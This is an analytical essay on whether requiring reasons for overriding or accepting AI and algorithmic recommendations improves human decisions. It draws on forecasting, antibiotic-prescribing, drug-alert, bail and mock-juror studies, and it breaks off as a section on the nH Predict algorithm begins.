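The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose checking a recommendation lowers the reviewer's utility by 0.5, and 10% of checks find an error whose correction raises utility by 10. If overriding doesn't lower utility, checking changes expected utility by 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = +0.5, so the reviewer checks. If overriding lowers utility by 6, each correction adds only 4, and checking changes expected utility by 0.1 × 4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The reviewer then stops checking and accepts every recommendation.

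A reviewer who happened to learn of an error would still correct it, since correcting it is worth 10 and overriding costs 6. But the override cost stops the reviewer from looking for errors, as would any override cost above 5 in this example. Adding a cost of 6 to accepting as well would make checking worthwhile again, because the reviewer would then face the same cost either way.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) analyses a similar choice, in which a reviewer decides how long to check AI-written work. Finding an existing error takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and dealing with it later if it is missed takes c minutes. Checking is worth the time only if the AI's error rate is above κ / (c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, this threshold is about 0.85%.

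Repair time acts here like a deviation cost, because the reviewer spends it only after finding an error. If a demanding approval process raised R to 300 minutes, the break-even error rate would rise to about 1.7%. An AI with a 5% error rate would still be worth checking, but the best checking time would fall from about 8.9 minutes to 5.5. The share of work released with an error would roughly double, from 0.85% to 1.7%.

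Lijo also ran an experiment on an AI reviewer whose prompt stated explicit costs. The reviewer checked either everything or nothing, and it switched near the error rate at which checking broke even. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment varied the stated error rate rather than the cost of repairs, and people may well not switch so sharply.

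Solving a problem without AI takes effort, even if overriding the AI's advice adds none. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) model a person who either accepts AI advice or solves the problem independently. A correct answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one brings a penalty β, and the effort of solving the problem subtracts λ from the payoff (λ here is not the loss-aversion multiplier). The person accepts the advice if the AI's chance of being right is at least their own chance minus λ / (γ + β). If γ and β are both 1 and λ is 0.2, someone who would be right 80% of the time accepts advice that is right only 70% of the time.

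This adds to any deviation cost, and two-way justification might not remove it, since a person can often explain an acceptance without solving the problem. Holstein and colleagues suggest a bonus for correct independent answers. In the example, a bonus of 0.25 would cancel the effect, because an 80% chance of earning it is worth 0.2. They tested bonuses on 180 people classifying distorted images. Limiting the bonus to images on which the AI was not expected to outperform people reduced over-reliance and improved results, but a fixed bonus on every image led participants to put earning the bonus ahead of accuracy.

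*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) summarises a 2024 model of people with limited attention in which AI input improves accuracy overall but can also raise some error rates and make users work harder. Requiring a reason might also increase effort, if reviewers who expect to defend an override study the file more carefully first. It probably won't have this effect on reviewers who never open the file.

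### If the assumptions are wrong

Proposition 2 makes an override-only rule look harmful almost by definition, because it assumes that the reviewer shares the organisation's goals, reads the advice correctly and would choose the best threshold if left alone. The evidence on needless overrides gives good reason to doubt that all three assumptions hold.

Suppose the hospital considers harm three times as bad as needless caution, but a doctor who fears a lawsuit treats it as nine times as bad. That doctor's threshold is 10%, so the doctor keeps patients with risks between 10% and 25% whom the hospital would rather send home. A cost of 1.5 on overriding recommendations to discharge would raise the doctor's threshold to 25%, matching the hospital's. The same cost on overriding recommendations to admit would stop the doctor from discharging any patient the AI recommends admitting. A deviation cost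 can therefore make up for a difference in goals, but it may need to apply in one direction only.

Reputation can create such a difference without any bad faith. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, a 2025 paper about human advisers rather than AI, models experts who choose between safe and risky advice. In the model, safe advice produces no evidence of the expert's ability, so experts worried about their careers withhold some risky recommendations worth making.

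The reviewer may also misread the advice. Suppose the tool recommends admission and, taking everything into account, the patient's risk is 35%. A doctor who distrusts software keeps their own estimate of 22% and wrongly sends the patient home. A deviation cost of 0.2 lowers the threshold for admission to 20%, so the doctor admits the patient. The same cost does harm when a doctor trusts the tool too much. If the true risk is 15% but the recommendation has raised the doctor's estimate to 22%, the doctor would correctly discharge the patient without the cost, but admits them with it.

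Another assumption is that the organisation doesn't care about the reviewer's cost. If it does, perhaps because it pays for the time, giving up an override with a small benefit may be the right decision for everyone. The organisation still loses the time reviewers spend explaining the overrides they make, including the correct ones.

The later paper by McLaughlin and Spiess allows for differing goals and makes fewer assumptions about how people respond. It separates cases in which a person takes whichever action the tool recommends from cases in which the person does what they would have done without a recommendation. They also tested different recommendation rules in an online experiment where each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. People did better with recommendations designed to complement their judgment than with ones designed to be the best decisions based on the tool's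 data alone.

A deviation cost makes people comply with some recommendations they would otherwise have ignored. Its effect on the quality of decisions depends only on whether the tool's recommendation or the person's own choice would have been better in those cases. The tool's overall accuracy isn't enough to determine this. If reviewers are good at spotting its mistakes, a tool that is right 90% of the time could still be wrong in most of the cases where they were about to override it. Even a mediocre tool could be right in most of those cases if reviewers are bad at spotting its mistakes.

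## Trials that tested a required reason

Discouraging overrides should help most where people often change recommendations that didn't need changing. Sales forecasting looks like such a field. Software predicts future sales from past sales, and staff can adjust the forecasts. In the companies described in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, staff adjusted 75% of forecasts on average.

Some of those changes are sensible. A forecast based on past sales takes no account of next month's promotion, so someone who knows about the promotion should raise the figure. In ordinary months they should usually leave it alone. Earlier researchers had found that forecasters made unnecessary changes to reliable forecasts, and that when there was a special event they ignored the forecast, although it would have been an ideal starting point.

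In *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*, Goodwin (2000) ran an experiment on three simple ways to help forecasters use statistical forecasts. The first made the statistical forecast the default, so forecasters had to explicitly request a change. The second required them to record a reason for any change (override-only justification). The third asked them for an adjustment ("add 20") instead of a new forecast ("120"). With either of the first two, people made better use of the statistical forecasts and were more accurate. Asking for adjustments was less successful.

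This is the clearest experimental result in favour of an override-only rule, because Goodwin measured accuracy as well as agreement. It also fits the model in which every override takes the same extra effort, so people give up the ones with the smallest expected benefit. Someone with only a hunch may not write a sentence to move a forecast from 100 to 103, but someone who knows about a promotion will write one to adjust the forecast.

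Requiring forecasters to ask for a change also helped, even though they recorded no reason, so the benefit may have come from the small obstacle rather than from any thinking that the reason prompted. Forecasters in an experiment also have less to fear from a recorded reason than employees whose manager will read it.

### Explaining an antibiotic prescription

Viruses cause most colds and coughs. Antibiotics do not work against viruses, but doctors often prescribe them for these illnesses anyway. Healio's *Durable change in antibiotic prescribing requires long-term interventions* (2017) quotes the health policy researcher Jason Doctor as saying that at least one in three antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory infections in the United States is unnecessary.

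Meeker, Linder, Doctor and colleagues ran the largest trial of a required reason in this field, reported in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016). They randomised 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, and followed them for 18 months. The prompts applied prescribing guidelines and involved no AI.

The most relevant method here was "accountable justification". If a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis that did not call for one, a prompt asked for a free-text reason. The reason then appeared in the patient's medical record as an "antibiotic justification note", visible to colleagues. If the clinician left the box empty, the note read "no justification given". Cancelling the prescription removed the request, so the rule applied only to overrides.

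The researchers tested two other methods at the same time. One showed clinicians alternatives when they started to order an antibiotic, and the other sent them emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers. Each practice received none, one, two or all three methods. According to the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the idea behind all three was that many clinicians already know the guidelines, so teaching them again may achieve little.

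In practices with accountable justification, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, where clinicians had received only a short course on the guidelines. The prompt's effect was the difference between the two falls, about 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), which is less than half of the total fall in the practices that used it.

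The emails comparing clinicians with top performers cut inappropriate prescribing by 5.2 points, and the suggested alternatives had no statistically significant effect. Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports that the two successful methods prevented one unnecessary prescription for every eight patients, which matches the sum of their separate effects. Accountable justification alone prevented about one for every 14 patients.

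To check for wrong acceptances, meaning patients who went without an antibiotic they needed, Meeker and colleagues looked for patients who came back within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection after a visit without antibiotics. In control practices, about 0.4% did. The rate was clearly higher in only one of the seven combinations of methods, at about 1.4%, and that combination paired accountable justification with the comparison emails. With seven combinations, one high rate could be chance, but it is also the harm one would expect if pressure to follow a guideline went slightly too far. Even if the increase is real, it is small compared with the number of needless prescriptions avoided.

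Because the prompt depended on the diagnosis, clinicians could also prescribe without giving a reason by recording a diagnosis for which antibiotics are acceptable, and prescribing rates would not show whether they had done so.

The effect faded once the prompts stopped. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, followed the same practices for another 12 months. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in practices that had used accountable justification, while it continued to fall in control practices, from 14.2% to 11.8%, as Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) also reports. The gap between the two groups shrank from about 8 percentage points to less than 2. In practices that had received the comparison emails,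 inappropriate prescribing rose less, from 4.8% to 6.3%.

It looks more as if clinicians avoided the prompt while it was there than learned from it. If a year and a half of writing reasons had taught them to prescribe differently, the gap should have lasted longer. An organisation that wants the benefit probably has to keep the rule running and keep spending clinicians' time on it.

The team's earlier, smaller pilot of the same three methods, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016), found no clear effect. The later review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* gives the pilot's result as an odds ratio of 0.98, where 1 means no effect, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 2.29. That interval includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds of prescribing,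 so the pilot is only weak evidence against the larger trial. Consistent with the larger trial, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials in children, found more consistent reductions from methods built on accountability and feedback than from stand-alone digital tools.

### Why doctors click past drug alerts

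Requiring a written reason cut antibiotic prescribing, but doctors still override most drug-interaction alerts, even though hospitals have asked for reasons on them for years. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from a US health agency, notes that clinicians ignore many warnings, especially ones they consider clinically unimportant.

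Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested whether requiring clinicians to respond to an alert would make it more effective. The alert warned against combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with common anti-inflammatory painkillers, since together they can cause bleeding. One group of clinicians saw a standard commercial alert that they could pass without responding, while the other group saw a customized alert and had to respond before continuing.

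In one trial, clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the 464 alerts that required a response and 28% of the 560 that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A forced response is weaker than a written explanation, but it is close to what a doctor does when choosing the first reason on a menu.

The explanation is probably that few alerts are worth acting on. In an invented example, 5 of every 100 alerts point to a real danger that the doctor has missed, checking an alert properly takes a minute, and choosing a reason takes three seconds. A hurried doctor who overrides every alert spends five minutes choosing reasons. A doctor who checks every alert spends 100 minutes checking, finds the five dangers, and saves 15 seconds by not having to give reasons in those five cases. The required reason therefore gives the doctor almost no extra motive to check.

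The three seconds it takes to give a reason won't persuade doctors to accept an alert without reading it. If only five of every 100 patients with an alert are in danger, accepting every alert would mean cancelling or replacing a drug that was right for the other 95. For those 95, the doctor picks "benefit outweighs risk" and moves on, and after a few weeks does the same for the five in danger. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015), a study of a Japanese hospital that used a password in place of a reason, describes how too many alerts lead doctors to override the important ones along with the rest.

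A drug interaction alert can be pharmacologically correct and still be poor advice for a particular patient. *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Chazard, Boudry and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,047 hospital stays of patients taking warfarin or a related drug, to see what happened to their blood clotting when doctors added or stopped drugs on the official list of interactions. Most of the drug changes had no significant link with the dangerous results that the list would predict, and some were linked to a lower risk than usual. This does not necessarily mean the pharmacology was wrong. Doctors who already know about an interaction adjust the dose and order more blood tests, so they learn nothing new from the alert. Chazard and colleagues suggest using hospitals' own outcome data to decide which alerts to show.

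The antibiotic prompt was tested under much more favorable conditions. It appeared only for diagnoses where an antibiotic was seldom the right answer, so an override was usually a mistake. Most patients would get better without the drug. The clinician's explanation also went into the record under the clinician's name, where "no justification given" would look bad. These trials cannot show how much each of these differences contributed.

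### A stop that doctors could hardly get past

Strom's team also tested an alert that was very hard to override. The trial ran at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006 to February 2007 and targeted orders combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. For half of the 1,981 clinicians, the software showed a "nearly hard stop" that essentially prevented them from ordering the two drugs together. The rest worked under the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist warned them of the risk, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

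The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. With the hard stop, 57.2% of alerts succeeded (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% (20 of 148) under usual practice. By that measure, the hard stop is one of the most effective prompts tested.

According to Penn Medicine, the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group did not receive a drug when they needed it. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days. None of the four came to harm.

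The four known delays were wrong acceptances, but the trial's measure of success did not separate them from right ones. If a doctor gave up on an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed and did not reorder it within 10 minutes, the case counted as a "desired response". The hard stop produced roughly 85 more desired responses than usual practice would have, or about 21 avoided combinations for each known delay. Whether that is worth a dangerous delay depends on how often the combination causes serious bleeding, which the compliance figures don't measure. The review board had good reason to stop the trial, but its decision does not show that the hard stop did more harm than good overall.

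Neither of Strom's trials tested a required reason in the strict sense, but they are useful because the same team tested both a weak and a strong barrier to doctors overriding drug warnings. Requiring a response did not reduce wrong overrides, while nearly prohibiting overrides reduced them indiscriminately. When alerts are usually irrelevant, there may be no intermediate level of difficulty that stops careless overrides but allows good ones, because a doctor who hasn't read the alert cannot tell which kind of override they are making.

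Reviews of these systems are more favorable than the two trials might suggest. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, nearly all of which reported better prescribing. Most of those that followed patients also reported better outcomes. The exceptions include the four delays and a hospital where surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged surgeons to give preventive antibiotics for a shorter time. An alert can evidently improve prescribing even when doctors override it most of the time. A hospital may reasonably keep an alert that stops one bad prescription in ten and has few drawbacks.

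### Extra work for correcting an AI

The prescribing trials are old, and doctors may treat a familiar drug warning differently from an AI's suggestion. In the closest test with AI suggestions, Beck and colleagues randomised 2,784 people who judged AI-generated suggestions in an annotation task. Accepting a suggestion took no further work, but some participants had to supply the correct answer when they marked one as wrong.

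The participants who had to make corrections were less engaged with the task and more likely to accept incorrect suggestions. The deviation-cost model predicts more acceptances, and here the researchers could tell that some of the additional ones were wrong. Supplying a correct answer differs from giving a reason, though, because it can take longer and a participant may know that a suggestion is wrong without knowing what is right. Reviewers at banks and hospitals usually have to supply an alternative decision whether or not they must give a reason, so the result also applies to ordinary overriding.

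*SimClinician* (2025), a simulation of clinicians responding to an AI's suggested mental health diagnoses, points in a similar direction but deserves much less weight. Adding a confirmation step raised acceptance, and overrides that escalated care beyond the AI's suggestion fell by 2 to 3 percentage points under two of the three decision policies. The third policy, by design, produced almost no such overrides even without the step. Simulated clinicians respond to friction as they are programmed to, so these results are useful for checking a design's logic but are not evidence about people.

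### Reasons for both answers

Tao and colleagues tested two-way justification with students at a US university. The students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for a data analysis. The AI model GPT-4.1 then produced eight suggestions for improving each proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flawed ones recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant source of data, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal. Of 152 suggestions checked, 147 were as intended.

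One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion without explaining why, while another group of 64 had to write a brief reason for every decision.

| | No reasons | Reasons for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |
| Right decisions out of eight, on average | 4.6 | 5.8 |

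The last row follows from the first two. The fall in wrong acceptances was statistically significant for each of the four kinds of flaw. The small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions could be due to chance. The fall in students who accepted everything could be too, though it was closer to statistical significance (p = 0.068).

Students became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, which suggests that having to write something made at least some of them examine the suggestions more carefully. If writing had only made accepting less attractive, they would probably have accepted fewer sound suggestions as well.

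Requiring more clicks did not have this effect. A third group could accept all eight suggestions at once, as in commercial writing tools, and 32.3% of them did. Almost the same share accepted all eight in the group that had to decide on each suggestion separately. In Goodwin's experiment, however, an extra step improved decisions without requiring a reason. The results may differ because the forecasters were tinkering, which a small obstacle is enough to stop, but such an obstacle doesn't make people read a suggestion they were going to accept anyway.

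Tao and colleagues are cautious about why the rule worked. Students who wrote reasons took much longer (a median of 297 seconds versus 121, excluding those who accepted everything), and the extra time alone may have helped. Being asked for reasons may also have made students suspect that something was wrong with the suggestions. The researchers think suspicion can't be the whole explanation, because students didn't turn against the sound suggestions. They propose adding a group that would write something equally long without evaluating anything.

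Students often gave little reasoning. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "stronger evidence" and "worth adding", and some wrote "Not really necessary" beside every flawed suggestion. Twenty-four students rejected the made-up theory because it contradicted their proposal or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 students questioned whether the theory was true. A student who rejects a false theory because it doesn't fit would presumably accept a false theory that supports their proposal.

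This also limits who benefits. Some students spotted the invented theory because they already knew something about theories of learning. Writing a reason lets people use what they know, so it offers little to someone who knows nothing relevant. Tao and colleagues could not test this, because the activity was anonymous and they had not measured students' prior knowledge.

Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would meet in normal use, and the benefit of requiring reasons depends on that share. At that rate, requiring reasons avoids about 12 wrong acceptances per 100 decisions. If only 10% of suggestions were flawed and students behaved in the same way, it would avoid between two and three. The reasons added about 22 seconds per suggestion, so the time spent on each wrong acceptance avoided would rise from about 3 minutes to about 15. That much time is justified for a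 decision about someone's liberty, but not for correcting a comma. Students might also catch a smaller share of flaws if flaws were rarer, because people pay less attention when they seldom find anything wrong.

The activity was ungraded and took place in a single course, and the researchers did not assess whether the revised proposals were better. Students also had no reason to fear for their jobs if they disagreed with the AI. According to Tao and colleagues, the only earlier study of such justifications in writing classes combined them with a full teaching programme, so it could not show the effect of the justifications alone.

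### Does explaining a judgment improve it?

Outside AI, evidence is mixed on whether explaining a judgment improves it. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) taught people to make numerical judgments from several cues and asked them to justify their answers in some randomly chosen trials. In two experiments, this made people less confident but changed neither their accuracy nor how they reached their judgments.

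People in that task made their own judgments and had no advice to examine. Tao's students had a specific claim they could find fault with, and giving a reason may be more useful in that case. But losing confidence without becoming more accurate would be bad for someone reviewing a machine's recommendation, since a less confident person may be readier to defer to it. A rule that requires reasons only for overrides would produce this doubt in the people who were about to disagree.

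Experienced professionals may not respond much to formal demands either. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which automated systems sometimes failed or misled them. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. That is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

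### The comparison that is missing

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared all four possible rules on one task: requiring no reasons, reasons for overriding, reasons for accepting, or reasons for both. Goodwin's results with forecasters and Meeker's with clinicians show the effect of requiring reasons for overriding, while Tao's results with students show the effect of requiring reasons for both answers. Comparing these results would not isolate the effect of requiring reasons for only one answer, because the people, the tasks and the quality of the advice differed.

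A trial with all four groups could also separate two explanations that existing trials leave tangled together. One is that a reason is a nuisance which people avoid by choosing the other answer. The other is that it makes people check the answer they were about to give. Compared with asking for no reasons, the two explanations predict different results:

| Reasons required for | If reasons are only a nuisance | If reasons only prompt checking |
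|---|---|---|
| Overrides | More acceptances, both right and wrong | Fewer wrong overrides |
| Acceptances | Fewer acceptances, both right and wrong | Fewer wrong acceptances |
| Both | No change, if the nuisance is equal | Fewer mistakes of both kinds |

Both explanations are probably partly true, with the balance depending on the task. Tao's results are closer to the right-hand column, and those of Beck and colleagues are closer to the left. The group that explains only acceptances would be especially informative because none of these trials included one. If asking for reasons mainly prompts people to check, and most of the harm from a tool comes from people accepting wrong recommendations, that group might do nearly as well as the group that explains both acceptances and overrides, while writing less.

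Tao's classroom activity could easily be adapted for such a trial by adding two groups and a text box that appears after only one of the two answers. The trial would need more students, because the difference between a one-sided and a two-sided rule is likely to be smaller than the 24-point difference between writing reasons and writing none. Detecting a difference half that size with the same reliability would take about four times as many students in each group, or roughly 1,000 in all.

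## Blame, cover and performance targets

The students in Tao's experiment could reject the AI's suggestions without worrying about their jobs. At work, an override is usually recorded under the name of the person who made it. If it goes badly, the record shows that the tool was right and that this person chose otherwise. Someone who accepts a bad recommendation can point out that the tool made it. This difference in expected blame is part of the deviation cost, and it can be large even when giving a reason takes two seconds.

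A school therapist quoted in the New Yorker described the worry about ignoring software that labels someone high risk: "you're just going to let them go?" Users can also shift some of the blame to the tool. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a summary of MIT research, reports that AI input diffuses users' perceived responsibility for racial bias.

### Bail decisions in Kentucky

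The best field evidence comes from a change in Kentucky's bail law. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied more than 130,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The algorithmic tool was a simple checklist.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge, who decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. The officer has already scored the defendant on 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case is pending adds 7 points. Totals of 0 to 5 count as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer tells the judge the risk level but not the points.

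From 8 June 2011, a new law set release without money bail as the recommendation for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. Judges who wanted to set money bail against this recommendation had to give a reason, but this was about as light as an override-only requirement can be, since a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

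After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants. This suggests that the recommendations did more than inform judges about risk, since a judge who already knows a defendant's risk level learns nothing more about that person from the law's recommendation.

Albright then looked at defendants close to the cutoff. Someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but only the first gets the recommendation. The judge also hears a different label for each, and people with 14 points are more likely to have a felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law too, so Albright subtracted the gap between the two groups before the law from the gap after it.

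| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between scores of 13 and 14 | Risk label, past felonies | Risk label, past felonies, recommendation |
| Gap in release without money bail | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

Judges released only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 without money bail, so the remaining 6.2 percentage points are an increase of about 40%.

Some of that could still be an effect of information, because officers did not have to mention the risk level until the law took effect. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using it by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. Crossing that line changed decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which implies that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the estimated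 effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40%. Earlier drafts gave 40% or 50%, and the 50% figure also appears in Camner McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works.

The law was about 150 pages long and also changed other things. It required police to issue citations instead of arresting people for many minor offences, so Albright removed those offences from the data. The study covers less than three months before the law, which makes the "before" estimates less precise.

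### Was it cover?

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced for the visible kind of mistake, releasing someone who is then arrested again. Once the law recommended release, Albright told Camner McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

The data are strong evidence against the idea that judges simply learned more about risk. Judges didn't need a label to see that defendants with only a misdemeanour charge and a score of zero were low risk, yet release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in those cases, from 66%.

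Cover is harder to separate from explanations that have nothing to do with predicting risk. Judges may have felt that they ought to follow a statute, learned how much risk the legislature would tolerate, treated the recommendation as a default, or preferred not to give a reason. Any of these would also have increased releases in exactly the cases where the recommendation applied. Albright did not measure blame, and the direct evidence about it is anecdotal, such as New York judges saying in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. Cover is plausible, partly because Kentucky's judges are elected, but the 30–40% is the recommendation's total effect, whatever the reasons for it.

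It is also the combined effect of the recommendation and the requirement to justify departing from it, because the same law introduced both. The requirement can't have deterred judges much. Even after the increase, they released only about half of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, so they were overriding about half of the recommendations.

Fear of blame gave judges little reason to avoid demanding money bail, since doing so rarely leads to a visible mistake. A judge who released someone against a recommendation to detain would be much more exposed to blame, as the model with a penalty for overrides that go wrong predicts. Kentucky's law included no recommendations to detain, so the study can't show how much that exposure would deter overrides.

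Judges departed from the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. In a March 2024 draft, Albright found that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated the two groups similarly at the same risk levels. Afterwards, white defendants at low or moderate risk were about 10 points more likely to avoid money bail than Black defendants at the same risk levels.

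Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, it shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less. One possible reason is that they expected less political cover in racially mixed counties, but those counties differ in other ways, and the pattern lost statistical significance once Albright controlled for which counties were rural. The April 2025 version leaves out the racial analysis. The result is still a reason not to assume that a shared recommendation will make treatment more equal, because the people free to depart from it may do so unevenly.

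The reform increased releases without money bail, but a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) found that it had little or no effect on incarceration rates. This does not necessarily contradict Albright, who counted judges' first bail decisions. Some of the people who avoided money bail under the new law would probably have paid it and been released anyway.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

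Researchers can test blame more directly by describing a case, changing one fact and asking people who was at fault. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer did this with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each participant read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and whose patient then came to harm.

When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than doctors who rejected it. Overriding the AI was therefore risky when it meant departing from normal practice. When the AI recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not make participants similarly lenient, so doctors seem to have had little to gain or lose by overriding it.

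In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided against the radiologist if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with about 50% if the AI had missed it too.

Two other results from that experiment point the other way. Jurors did not clearly blame the radiologist less when the AI had made the same mistake than when there was no AI, so agreeing with the AI may provide less cover than people expect. Jurors were also more forgiving of the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Without that information, a juror knows about the one override that ended badly but not about the false alarms that the radiologist was right to dismiss.

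Users also run some risk of blame when they accept a recommendation. When a system is much better than its user, managers may overestimate how much the user contributed and blame the user for a bad result, even though trusting the system was sensible.

These experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with each other. Doctors also act on what they expect a court to do, and they may be wrong. A written reason could even make doctors less afraid to override, because a note such as "The flagged area is a known artefact, unchanged since the last scan" is much easier to defend two years later than an unexplained override. A rushed doctor who writes only "disagree" does not get this benefit.

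### Answering for the result or for the reasoning

Fear of blame can make people defer to a tool, but expecting to answer for a decision can also make them check the tool's advice. Psychologists have studied both effects, mostly with student participants and cockpit simulators.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, shows how readily people can follow a tool when nobody questions their decisions. Students flew simulated flights with an aid that told them when to act. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of students followed all six. The aid was still useful, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

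Skitka, Mosier and Burdick added accountability to this kind of task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events that the aid had failed to report and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. They were accountable both when they followed the aid and when they ignored it. The experiment therefore supports holding people to account for both choices, but it provides little evidence about a rule that requires only people who disagree with the aid to explain themselves.

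Other results are mixed. Accountability had no significant effect on the airline pilots in the earlier study by Mosier and colleagues. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid misidentified more targets than the others, but only when they were not held accountable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

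Some of the variation may depend on whether people have to answer for how a decision turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they reached it (process accountability). Suppose a caseworker, without opening the file, accepts a recommendation to cut someone's benefits, and the recommendation happens to be correct. The caseworker has nothing to fear from a manager who looks only at results, but would have to admit to one who asks about the process that they never opened the file.

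Many researchers on judgment prefer process accountability, which means judging people on how they decide, although some studies favour judging them on outcomes. These researchers worry that people who expect to be judged on results become anxious, think less flexibly and stick with failing decisions. Such people can follow a tool's recommendation to have an excuse whatever happens, but that excuse doesn't help if they have to explain what they checked.

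In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock argued that being asked for reasons improves people's thinking mainly when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves and don't know what answer their audience wants. If they know the preferred answer, they tend to move towards it. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend what they have done.

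Override-only rules can fall short in both respects. Reviewers who see a recommendation may assume that the organisation wants them to follow it, and the request for a reason often appears only after they click "reject". Experienced reviewers expect the request, which may prompt some thought beforehand, but they also know that they can avoid it by accepting the recommendation.

Process accountability has drawbacks too. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, people worked alongside an AI partner, and some expected to have to justify their decision strategy. Those who did took longer to decide and did worse on their own part of the task, although they shared more resources and their AI partners did better. A trial in India, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is testing how accountability for an AI's errors affects people who forecast product demand, and is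 due to finish in December 2027.

### Targets for staying close to nH Predict

An organisation can also discourage staff from disagreeing with a tool, without asking for reasons, by setting a target for how closely they follow it. The best-known example involves nH Predict, an algorithm from naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how long the patient will need care, for example in a nursing home after a fracture. The prediction works like a recommendation once staff have a target for matching it.

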